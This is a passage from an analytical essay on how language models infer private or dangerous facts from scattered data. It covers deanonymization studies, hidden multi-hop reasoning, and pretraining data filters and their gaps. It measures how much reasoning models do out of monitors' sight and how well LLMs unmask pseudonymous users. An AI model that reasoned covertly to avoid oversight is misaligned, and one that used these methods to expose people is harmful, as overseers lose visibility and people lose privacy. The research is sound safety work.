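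Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the beginning. The VaultGemma Team (2025) explains in *VaultGemma* that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised private details during pretraining. VaultGemma has a billion weights, and its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. When the researchers tested it with about a million samples from its training data, they found no memorised passages, although they found some in every earlier Gemma model.

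The guarantee made VaultGemma much less capable, and it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On a trivia test it scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Private training may lower trivia scores especially sharply because it limits how much a model can learn from any one document, and obscure facts appear in few documents.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Before training, the researchers packed documents into sequences of this length, so a long document could be split across several. Sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate item under the guarantee.

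A fact that appears in many sequences therefore has much weaker protection. The limit on ε for a group of sequences is the limit for one sequence multiplied by the number in the group, and δ grows as well. If the Arctic laboratory's three records were in three sequences, the combined limit would be 6, which allows a ratio of about 400. Ten sequences would raise the limit to 20 and the ratio to nearly 500 million. The model might reveal far less in practice than these worst cases, but the guarantee no longer excludes large disclosures. A scientist's illness could be apparent from a cancelled lecture, a fundraising page and a dozen friends' posts, and the model could learn from all of them without exceeding the limit for any one sequence.

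A guarantee for each person would address this better, and it is feasible when the data are sorted by user account. Web text is not sorted this way, so to give the scientist such a guarantee, a developer would have to find every page that reveals something about the scientist, including pages that do not name them.

### Why dangerous knowledge has no budget

Suppose a hundred papers in a model's training data explain parts of a dangerous laboratory technique. Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one of them. Removing one may make almost no difference anyway, because the other 99 teach much the same thing, so a model could satisfy a very strict guarantee and still explain the technique. The VaultGemma team describes its model's ability to learn general knowledge as a strength of the method, and I agree that it is one for privacy. But a dangerous technique is also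 general knowledge, and it doesn't depend on any one paper, just as the make-up of Lincoln County doesn't depend on any one resident's form.

A developer could instead try to limit the combined influence of everything that supports the technique. The developer would first have to identify all of it, and it might include ordinary textbooks. Adding enough noise to hide their influence would also prevent the model from learning the harmless science in them.

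Danger also has no agreed unit. The number ε means the same for a salary as for a diagnosis, because it limits a ratio of probabilities. Quist's scores of 1, 100 and 10,000 for the three levels of secrecy are not a comparable scale. Nobody has shown that a Secret fact does a hundred times the damage of a Confidential one, or that the damage from two facts is at most the sum of their separate damages. Composition sets that kind of upper limit on privacy loss, but for dangerous knowledge, two documents that are each useless alone could together supply a complete method.

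Background knowledge makes this harder still. Differential privacy can ignore it because the guarantee limits only what one record adds, however much the reader ends up knowing. With a dangerous technique, the concern is what the reader ends up able to do. The same answer might be useless to a beginner but give a specialist the last missing step. A company that set a danger budget for its model's answers would have to count the same answer differently for each user, and it would need to know what that user had already learned from libraries, colleagues and other companies' models.

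## What language models infer from scattered information

Limiting what a model reveals requires some idea of how much it can infer. The evidence comes from three kinds of experiment. In the first, the clues are in text that the model reads when someone uses it. In the second, they are scattered across its training data, and none appears in the prompt. In the third, there are no clues, and the model has to derive the answer from general principles. Withholding one document would have made a difference in only some of these experiments, which matters because officials and judges usually argue about whether to withhold a single record.

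### Naming people from their writing

The newest of these experiments, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it. The models had no web search, no list of candidates and no other writing samples. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews and their authorship had never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

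That average combines very different results for different people. The researchers separately gave the model each reviewer's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. The pattern was the same on Reddit, a site where people post in themed forums under usernames. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of new comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and for 2% of those by people with no such history.

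The review contains the clues, but the model can use them only because it learned background knowledge from other writing by or about the reviewer. Deleting old posts does not change models already trained on them.

One part of the study comes close to measuring marginal contribution. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each of 34 recent papers on language technology. It could name at least one author for 12% of the papers from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The title and abstract were therefore enough for it to identify an author for about 70% as many papers as the full text, although 34 papers is a small sample. Disguising the writing style only partly prevents identification. When another model rewrote a set of private reviews to make their authors harder to recognise, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from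 about 41% to 15%.

Most people have not published enough for a model to recognise them from memory, but a model may still be able to match their accounts on different sites. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their real names. They tried to match each profile to one of about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so the researchers knew the correct matches, and they removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test.

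Performance is measured by precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of all the people with a match whom the system correctly identifies. A system can usually raise its precision by giving no answer when in doubt, but this lowers its recall. At 99% precision, the language models reached 45.1% recall, correctly matching about 445 people and making four or five mistakes. The baseline was adapted from an older statistical method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film profiles. It reached 0.1% recall, or one person.

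In a separate test, models with web access looked for the real names of 338 Hacker News users and found 226 of them, with 90% precision and at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers also tested the models on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They believe the models identified nine of the scientists, but could check only by judging how well each person fitted the transcript.

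The Supreme Court protected rap sheets in 1989 because of their "practical obscurity". Lermen and colleagues conclude that the same "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. They see lower cost as the main change, since a skilled investigator could have found the same clues by hand.

The recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not being very careful, and may have left more clues than a whistleblower would. Every profile in the main tests also had a match in the pool, which is rarely true in practice. The researchers therefore tested a simpler version of their system on another set of Reddit accounts. When only one account in 10,000 had a match, it still found about 9% of the possible matches at 90% precision. That rate is much lower, but it would expose many people on a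 site with millions of users.

Other research from 2026 found similar results. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task in several steps, on the Netflix data. Given very few clues about each person, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. *AgentDoxx* (2026) used 822 invented interviews based on public information about real people. Web search improved the results, but three models with freely downloadable weights could identify 15–28% of the people without it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), human researchers who started with a few hunches about who had written an anonymous paper chose the right person 11% of the time, compared with 42% for language models under the same conditions.

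Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. Under European data protection law, such unrequested linking makes it harder to treat a file as anonymous. More generally, a set of answers can be unacceptable even when each answer is acceptable on its own.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could guess eight attributes, such as age, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one invented example, a comment about waiting for a "hook turn" suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers have to make this unusual manoeuvre. OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time. However, the researchers had produced the reference answers by reading the profiles themselves, so this figure measures GPT-4's agreement with careful human readers,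 and both could have been wrong about the same person.

Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and similar details. The tool could delete the word "Melbourne", but it would leave indirect clues to the city, such as a mention of a hook turn. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Across the attributes they tested, the tool helped most where people had stated a fact outright, reducing accuracy from 85% to 44%. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 62% where human readers had found the attribute hardest to infer.

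Withholding one document would have protected some of these people, though mostly those who were already fairly safe. The clearest evidence is a test in which Lermen and colleagues split each of 9,781 Reddit users' comments into two sets, one from a general film forum and the other from specialised ones, and tried to match the sets using only the films discussed. For 48% of users, the two sets had just one film in common, so a match would have been impossible if the user had not mentioned that film in one of the forums. But even with that film, the system matched only 3.1% of these users at 90% precision. It matched 48.1% of those with ten or more shared films, most of whom would still have had at least nine if they had left one out.

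The figures do not measure what happens when one person deletes a comment, because they compare different people, and those who share more films probably also write more about each one. They do suggest that a single deletion rarely helps the people at greatest risk. The conference reviewers' case is slightly different, because a model cannot identify who wrote a review it never receives. But its ability to identify a reviewer probably comes from many documents, so it could identify the same person from their next review just as easily.

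### Clues scattered across training data

Out-of-context reasoning is harder to study, because outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data. A model that gives the right answer may have combined the clues, or the answer itself may have been in that data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, avoided this problem by training a model on information about places identified only by invented names. They wanted to know whether a model could still reconstruct a dangerous fact from the remaining hints after a developer had removed it from the training data.

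Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, on 25,225 short examples about five cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. Each example gave only the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city. For instance, one might put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers then asked the model which city a label stood for, using a fresh prompt that contained no distances and requiring an immediate answer with no written reasoning. On average, the model named the right city 56% of the time.

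No single example could have revealed the answer. On a globe, one distance places a city somewhere on a circle. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which is right. The model received no instructions to do this geometry. It was trained only to predict distances, and it seems to have inferred where the places were because that improved its predictions.

The researchers added several controls to rule out simpler explanations. They chose the labels at random, so the model could not have seen them before. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, because a model that learned that City 50337 was close to Brussels could guess Paris without combining anything. They also changed the distances slightly, so the model could not match them to a table it had memorised. Finally, because a model that always answered "Paris" would be right about one place in five,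 they measured how often the model gave each answer when asked about one of the other labels. Accuracy was well above this baseline.

In another of the study's tasks, the model was trained only on the results of individual coin flips and had to work out how biased each coin was. This is an almost pure case of accumulation, because each flip reveals very little. If one coin lands heads 80% of the time and another 70%, a single head favours the first by only 8 to 7. The researchers calculated that telling these two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The fine-tuned models gave probabilities for each bias, and from these the researchers could identify which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

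The models also had clear failures. Most rarely gave the coin's exact bias when asked for it. In a task about unnamed mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 could usually describe "add 14" after seeing only inputs and outputs, but it struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When the examples came from a mixture of two functions with no labels, it did poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. The researchers concluded that models of that time were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous, because that would require much more complicated reasoning.

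Their training data was also unusually helpful. Each place had 5,045 examples, nearly all in the same form and with the same label. The Arctic laboratory's three records would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents and connected only by the project number. On the other hand, GPT-3.5 was a weak model by today's standards, and it had to answer without writing anything out first. The experiment shows that models can make this kind of inference, but it gives little idea of how often they do so from ordinary web text.

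Later experiments found that models can also draw conclusions about themselves. According to the summary in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure, although no training example described it that way. Another model, trained to give nineteenth-century bird names, began to behave in general as if it were in the nineteenth century.

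In the city and coin experiments, withholding one document would have made no difference. The model would still have had 5,044 other distances for the same city. Each example was redundant, like each of the two public copies of the ship's sailing date, and only a limit on the total number of examples could have kept the city secret.

### Joining two facts

Many secrets depend on a chain of different facts rather than a mass of similar ones. In the Arctic example, the project number links the scientist in one record to the batteries in another. Researchers study this with two-hop questions, which require using one fact to find another. For example, a model might have to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. It must first recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

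This is easy if the model can write "86" before continuing. The experiments mostly test whether it can answer immediately, because researchers want to know how much reasoning a model can do without leaving a written record that people could monitor. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, compared models of different ages on facts that they had learned in ordinary training:

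| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% correct | 3.9% correct |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% correct | 7% correct |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% correct | 34% correct |

With four facts, every model did little or no better than chance. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. The results for the two newer models also depend on appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question. These numbers contain no useful information, but they raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions from 46% to 60%, perhaps because they let the model do more computation before answering. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have been hidden. Newer models have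 since overtaken all three, and the trend suggests they would do better.

Smaller models still do this very poorly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of several sizes and asked them about people's years of birth. When a question required only one fact, every model answered at least 99% correctly. When it required two, most were close to random guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Commercial models are much larger, which probably explains why Greenblatt's results are better.

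Older research is more pessimistic about whether models can combine facts, and it controls more carefully for shortcuts. A model may seem to join two facts when the answer was already in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in that data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts instead. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, that a character called Russ was married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall both facts, but when asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse without being able to write out the steps, they did no better than chance.

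In the same study, however, Llama 3, a small model from Meta, could combine the facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also answered correctly about 20% of the time when only one fact was invented and the other was something it already knew, such as who created a programming language. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one familiar fact made so much difference.

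*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. A language model processes text through a series of layers. In the small models the researchers trained, the lower layers correctly worked out the middle link, which here would be Hay. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about Hay, but learning single facts had trained them only to turn a finished answer into output. The models could therefore complete a chain only if they had already used its second fact as the second step of another chain. When the researchers changed the design so that information passed through the same layers twice, performance improved substantially. The weakness therefore comes from how these models are built and trained, and developers may be able to remove it.

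In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, the models that failed without written steps did well once they could write them, so this weakness offers less protection than it seems to. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their main obstacle is recalling the relevant facts. More reasoning seems to help with recall too, though much more when the model has at least a faint memory of the facts. Desai and colleagues found that on Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. On unfamiliar accounts, it reached only 8% even at the highest effort.

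Withholding one document works better against an inference that depends on a chain of facts than against one that draws on many similar clues, because a chain breaks if any link is missing. If the visitor log were the only page connecting the scientist to project 311, a model that had never seen the log could not make that connection, however well it reasoned. In practice, important facts are often repeated elsewhere. Balesni and colleagues gave their models 30 differently worded versions of each question and answer to help them learn the facts, so a model may not learn a fact that appears only once in a huge training set, even if nothing is withheld.

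The most important document to withhold may be one that contains no new facts. Llama 3 could combine facts without written steps when they were in the same document, but failed when they were in different ones. A compilation can therefore add something for a model even if every item in it is already public. For example, a local newspaper article that mentions both the scientist's visit and the batteries could help a model connect them. Under the keystone principle, the article is harmless because it only repeats two unclassified records. The Llama 3 result is a point against Quist's view that classifying such compilations achieves nothing, although a compilation adds less if the model can write out its reasoning.

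### Results that no document contains

A model may be able to infer something without any clues. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The models found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready a day later. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for 35 years, so the training data cannot have contained a proof.

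The models did have sources in a broader sense, because their training data contained a great deal of mathematics, probably including earlier attempts on the same problem. But proving the theorem went further than linking two published findings, as Don Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Someone who checked what each document in the training data revealed, alone or paired with any other, would not have found the proof.

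Withholding any one of the papers that the proof draws on from the training data would probably have made little difference, because textbooks and later papers repeat the important techniques. Testing this would require retraining the models without that paper. Removing a whole branch of mathematics might have prevented the proof, but it would also have made the models much worse at everything that uses that branch.

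Mathematics is unusually suited to this kind of inference. A theorem follows from definitions and axioms, so anyone who has those already has all the information needed to prove it and lacks only the argument. A computer can check a finished proof line by line, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail without anyone having to measure anything.

Laboratory science depends on facts that could have turned out differently. Reasoning may suggest that a drug will lower blood pressure, but only a trial can show whether it does and at what dose it starts to damage the liver. Swanson's suggestion about fish oil also needed a trial, and the Nth Country physicists could not be sure their design would work without actually testing it.

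Experiments also take practical skill that people seldom write down in full. By 1913, scientists knew that removing a dog's pancreas caused diabetes, and some suspected that the organ produced a substance that controlled blood sugar. A model with access to their papers might have produced the same hypothesis. But a team in Toronto still went through months of failed attempts in 1921 and 1922 before extracting insulin in a form doctors could safely give to patients.

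The boundary is not sharp. Many measurements are already public, and a model can combine them with theory to predict results that nobody has measured, or to choose which experiments to try first. An engineer could estimate how long the Arctic laboratory's batteries would last at −30 °C from published figures for similar batteries, but the estimate would have a margin of error that the laboratory's own test results would narrow. Withholding those results would therefore still deny a capable model some information, whereas withholding a mathematical conclusion may only delay the model in reaching it.

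A good test of derivation would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. Suitable models are beginning to appear. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, lists several others. Ranke-4B has versions with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM was trained only on English text written before 1913. Some model families with more recent cutoffs were built so that economists can test forecasts on events the model hasn't read about.

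Any such test depends on the training text containing nothing written after the cutoff. A scanned book may include a modern preface, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests TypewriterLM and similar models with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. The paper notes that a correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a modern account included by mistake.

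*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a different check, for a model trained on classical Chinese texts from before 1840. The paper uses chronicles that historians compiled after that date and measures how hard the text for each year is for the model to predict. If the cutoff held, the text should become harder to predict after 1840. It did, but the same happened with other models of older Chinese, including one trained on the test chronicle. The increase therefore cannot confirm the cutoff by itself, since later passages may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as changes in vocabulary.

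These checks look for leaks and do not test whether a model can rediscover anything. TypewriterLM is also small, with about 7 billion weights. It was trained on 54 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of the text that *Physics of Language Models* used for the 8-billion-weight models that could barely join two facts without written steps. If TypewriterLM failed to derive a theorem from 1920, that would be weak evidence of what a much larger model could do. A success would be much more informative, provided that nobody could find the theorem in its training text.

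## Removing dangerous material from training data

Leaving a document out of a model's training data resembles an official's decision to withhold a record, except that the document stays public. Developers have good reason to filter data before training, because it is very hard to remove knowledge from a model afterward.

The filters researchers have tested classify each document or word separately, so they cannot detect two harmless documents that would be dangerous together. How much this matters depends on how broadly a developer filters and how often the same facts recur.

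### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, gave an unusually full public account of a filter. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in, they used a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on "dual-use" subjects, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The procedure had four steps:

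1. A language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers. The researchers discarded terms that were also common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178.
2. Software searched about 410 million web documents for these terms. It kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, or about 92% of the total.
3. A classifier, which is a small model trained to sort documents, scored the rest in chunks. If any chunk scored above a set threshold, the software removed the whole document.
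4. The researchers trained a new model from scratch on what remained, repeating a little of it so that every model read the same amount of text.

A developer can also skip the third step and remove every document that contains two listed terms. This is simpler but discards a lot of harmless text. On a set of labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the dual-use ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the main training data, the list flagged 8.4% of documents, whereas the full procedure with a lenient threshold removed 0.9%.

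Building and running the filter added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. About two-thirds of that went on generating and labelling examples for the classifier, and the filtering run took a day and a half on 80 advanced chips. The share should be lower for larger models, because the computing needed to scan the text depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Expertise is a larger expense, since the collection of papers and test questions that the project relied on had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer who discovers a gap in the filter after training may have to train the model again.

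### What filtering did to test scores

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra scientific text. They tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. Anyone could score 46% on the original set by choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer without the question text. In a harder version, they did not present the options side by side, and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

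| Filter | Documents removed, main stage and final stage | Dual-use biology, options shown | Dual-use biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| List of terms throughout | 8.4% and 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| List of terms, with the classifier added in the final stage | 8.4% and 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering removed about half of the models' advantage over guessing when they could see the answer options, and nearly all of it when they could not. General knowledge hardly changed. The stricter filter did slightly worse on one dual-use test and slightly better on the other, so small differences between the two filters probably mean little. The researchers also stopped training while the models were still weak, once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original questions, so the experiment cannot show what the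 same filter would do to a leading model.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filter reduced a model's score on dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage:

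(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Anthropic's filtering did not significantly reduce the model's performance on general knowledge, prose or computer code. The researchers called the model "medium" in size but did not give the number of weights or the share of data they removed, so it is unclear whether their filter was more efficient than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on test documents that a language model had written. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, following written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that real training documents differed too much from the test documents.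 A filter's success rate on a test set may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work on web data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the main follow-up on language models, Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On questions from medical entrance and licensing exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing. They lost a little ability in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and none in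 unrelated subjects.

Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, but the largest of these models was still tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

Not every developer filters for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data. The report leaves detection tailored to particular harms to future work.

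### Material supplied after training

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of dual-use papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. They lacked facts about biology but could still understand a passage about it. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's processing of chosen subjects, made the models much worse at using the abstracts.

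The result matters because many models can now search the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, lists search tools among the limits on what any change to training can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find a dangerous document with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is fair when one page contains the whole fact, but weaker when someone has to know which ten pages contain the clues. The experiment did not test the second case, since each abstract contained the answer to its question.

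### Biological models without viral data

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. They predict missing parts of a protein or genome much as a language model predicts words. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Developers who want to release one openly therefore have few safeguards available, and some have left viral data out of the training set.

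The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, excluded viral proteins from its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses.

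*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) examined this more systematically. The study trained versions of an older protein model, ESM-2, without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. These models were worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but largely kept their ability with other proteins. The loss was greatest for viruses that infect humans, and larger models lost more. Later training on the missing kinds of data restored the lost performance. By contrast, the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted such training much better than models with other safeguards.

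The difference matters for policy because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason that a model's weights are safe to release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The argument is weak if the omitted data are easy to obtain.

Viral proteins should be easy to filter out because sequence databases normally record which organism each protein came from, whereas dangerous passages in ordinary prose have no comparable label. But general models and protein models are beginning to overlap. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that Anthropic's latest general models can predict the next unit of little-studied proteins, and that Claude Fable 5.2 did so better than every open protein model in the test. Developers of general models may therefore also have to decide whether to remove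 viral data.

### One document from every set

The keystone principle, which stops officials from dividing a secret into wholly unclassified pieces, can also guide a developer in removing training data. If a set of documents is enough for a model to reach a dangerous conclusion, the developer must remove at least one of them. If several sets would each be enough, the developer must remove at least one document from each.

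Suppose a model could work out what the Arctic laboratory is building from any of these sets:

- the battery notice, the visitor log and the harbour schedule;
- a newspaper article about the scientist's visit, and the harbour schedule;
- the visitor log and a conference programme that lists the scientist's talk on listening devices.

Removing the harbour schedule breaks the first two sets but leaves the third. Removing the visitor log breaks the first and third but leaves the second. No single document is in all three, so the developer must remove at least two, and the log and the schedule together would do. In symbols, if S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ are all the sufficient sets, the collection R of removed documents must satisfy

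R ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k.

Choosing the smallest such collection is a well-known hard problem in computer science, though a developer could accept a somewhat larger one. Listing the sufficient sets is much harder. The main training data for *Deep Ignorance* contained about 410 million documents, which make about 84 quadrillion pairs, and many conclusions would need three or more documents. The list also depends on the model. A better model might infer the scientist's interest in listening devices from older papers instead of the conference programme, in which case the visitor log alone would be a sufficient set.

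Broad filters partly avoid this problem. If a developer removes nearly everything about a specialised subject, nearly every sufficient set will lose a document, even though nobody has listed the sets. That may be why a crude list of terms worked so well in *Deep Ignorance*. But most of the removed documents belong to no dangerous set. Broad filters also fail when the pieces come from ordinary chemistry, engineering and shipping records, because no filter for one subject would remove them all.

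Rathi and Radford, as well as Chen and colleagues, suggest another approach, which is to estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a dangerous ability and remove the most influential pieces. Measuring marginal contribution in this way could catch a harmless-looking document that a subject filter would keep. But it could overlook duplicates, because each copy of a repeated fact adds almost nothing when the others are still in the data.

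### A hundred copies of one fact

Repetition is a problem for ordinary filters too. Suppose a fact appears in 100 documents and a filter catches each mention with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The probability that it catches all of them is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. On average, five copies survive. With the 98% success rate that O'Brien and colleagues measured for their list of terms, the probability rises to about 13%, and two copies survive on average. For a 95% chance of removing every copy, the filter would have to catch about 99.95% of them.

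A conclusion that depends on several facts is easier to prevent, because the filter only has to remove one of them completely. This helps little if all the facts are common. If three facts each appear in 100 documents, a filter that catches 95% of the documents containing them would completely remove at least one fact less than 2% of the time. But if one fact appears in only three documents, the filter would remove every copy of it about 86% of the time (0.95^3). A developer who knows which facts a conclusion depends on should concentrate on removing the rarest one.

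In practice, a filter's mistakes are correlated. A filter that misses one copy of a news report will probably miss identical copies, and one designed for English may miss every mention in another language. In the extreme case, a 95% filter would remove every copy of 95 facts out of 100, far more than the calculation suggests, but no copies of the other five.

A filter may not have to remove every copy of a fact, though, because models often need many repetitions to learn one. The two-hop experiments supplied 30 versions of each fact for this reason. A filter that cuts 100 copies to about five will almost always work if a model needs 30 copies, but it will fail about 88% of the time if the model needs only three. The same filter would leave about 500 copies of a fact that appeared 10,000 times, so this approach suits specialised facts better than common ones.

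The experiments support this reply. Rathi and Radford's classifier was wrong about 11% of the time by their own labels, so many medical words must have remained, yet the models learned very little medicine. When the researchers deliberately introduced more errors, even small increases made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious, but the models then lost more of their other abilities.

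Nobody knows how few copies of a fact the largest current models need to learn it. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. The tests on Reddit accounts showed that current models can also use extra reasoning to recover facts they learned only weakly. Thinning that works on today's model might therefore be inadequate for its successor, even if both are trained on the same data.

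### Section 4.7 and federal data

Before a government publishes data that developers might use, it can also consider the risk of combining that data with other information. Section 4.7 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied this idea to federal data and AI training. It described the mosaic effect without using the term, in wording taken from a 2018 law on open government data.

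The order gave a council of federal data officers 270 days, until late July 2024, to write initial guidelines for security reviews. The guidelines had to cover data that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or autonomous cyberattack tools. Agencies then had 180 days to review the data in their inventories and address the most serious weapons risks, including the ways someone could use the data to train AI.

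Those reviews were not due until about 22 January 2025, unless the council finished early. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January, so it no longer required agencies to complete them. It is not clear how many agencies already had. On 23 January, a new order required officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

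The revocation did not repeal the 2018 law, so agencies must still take into account what their data could reveal in combination. The definition in Young's January 2025 memorandum is based on that law, not on the revoked order. The revocation did remove a deadline and an explicit instruction to consider weapons and AI training together.

Even a completed review would have had limits, because an agency that checks its datasets one by one can overlook a dangerous combination, and removing a dataset from a website does not delete the copies developers have already downloaded. But a review of every agency's inventory under common guidelines could have revealed connections between different agencies' datasets that no single office would notice.

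### Biosecurity Data Levels

In 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed controls on new biological data before they reach AI developers. Their Biosecurity Data Levels sort data about viruses according to what a model could learn from them:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
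| 2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

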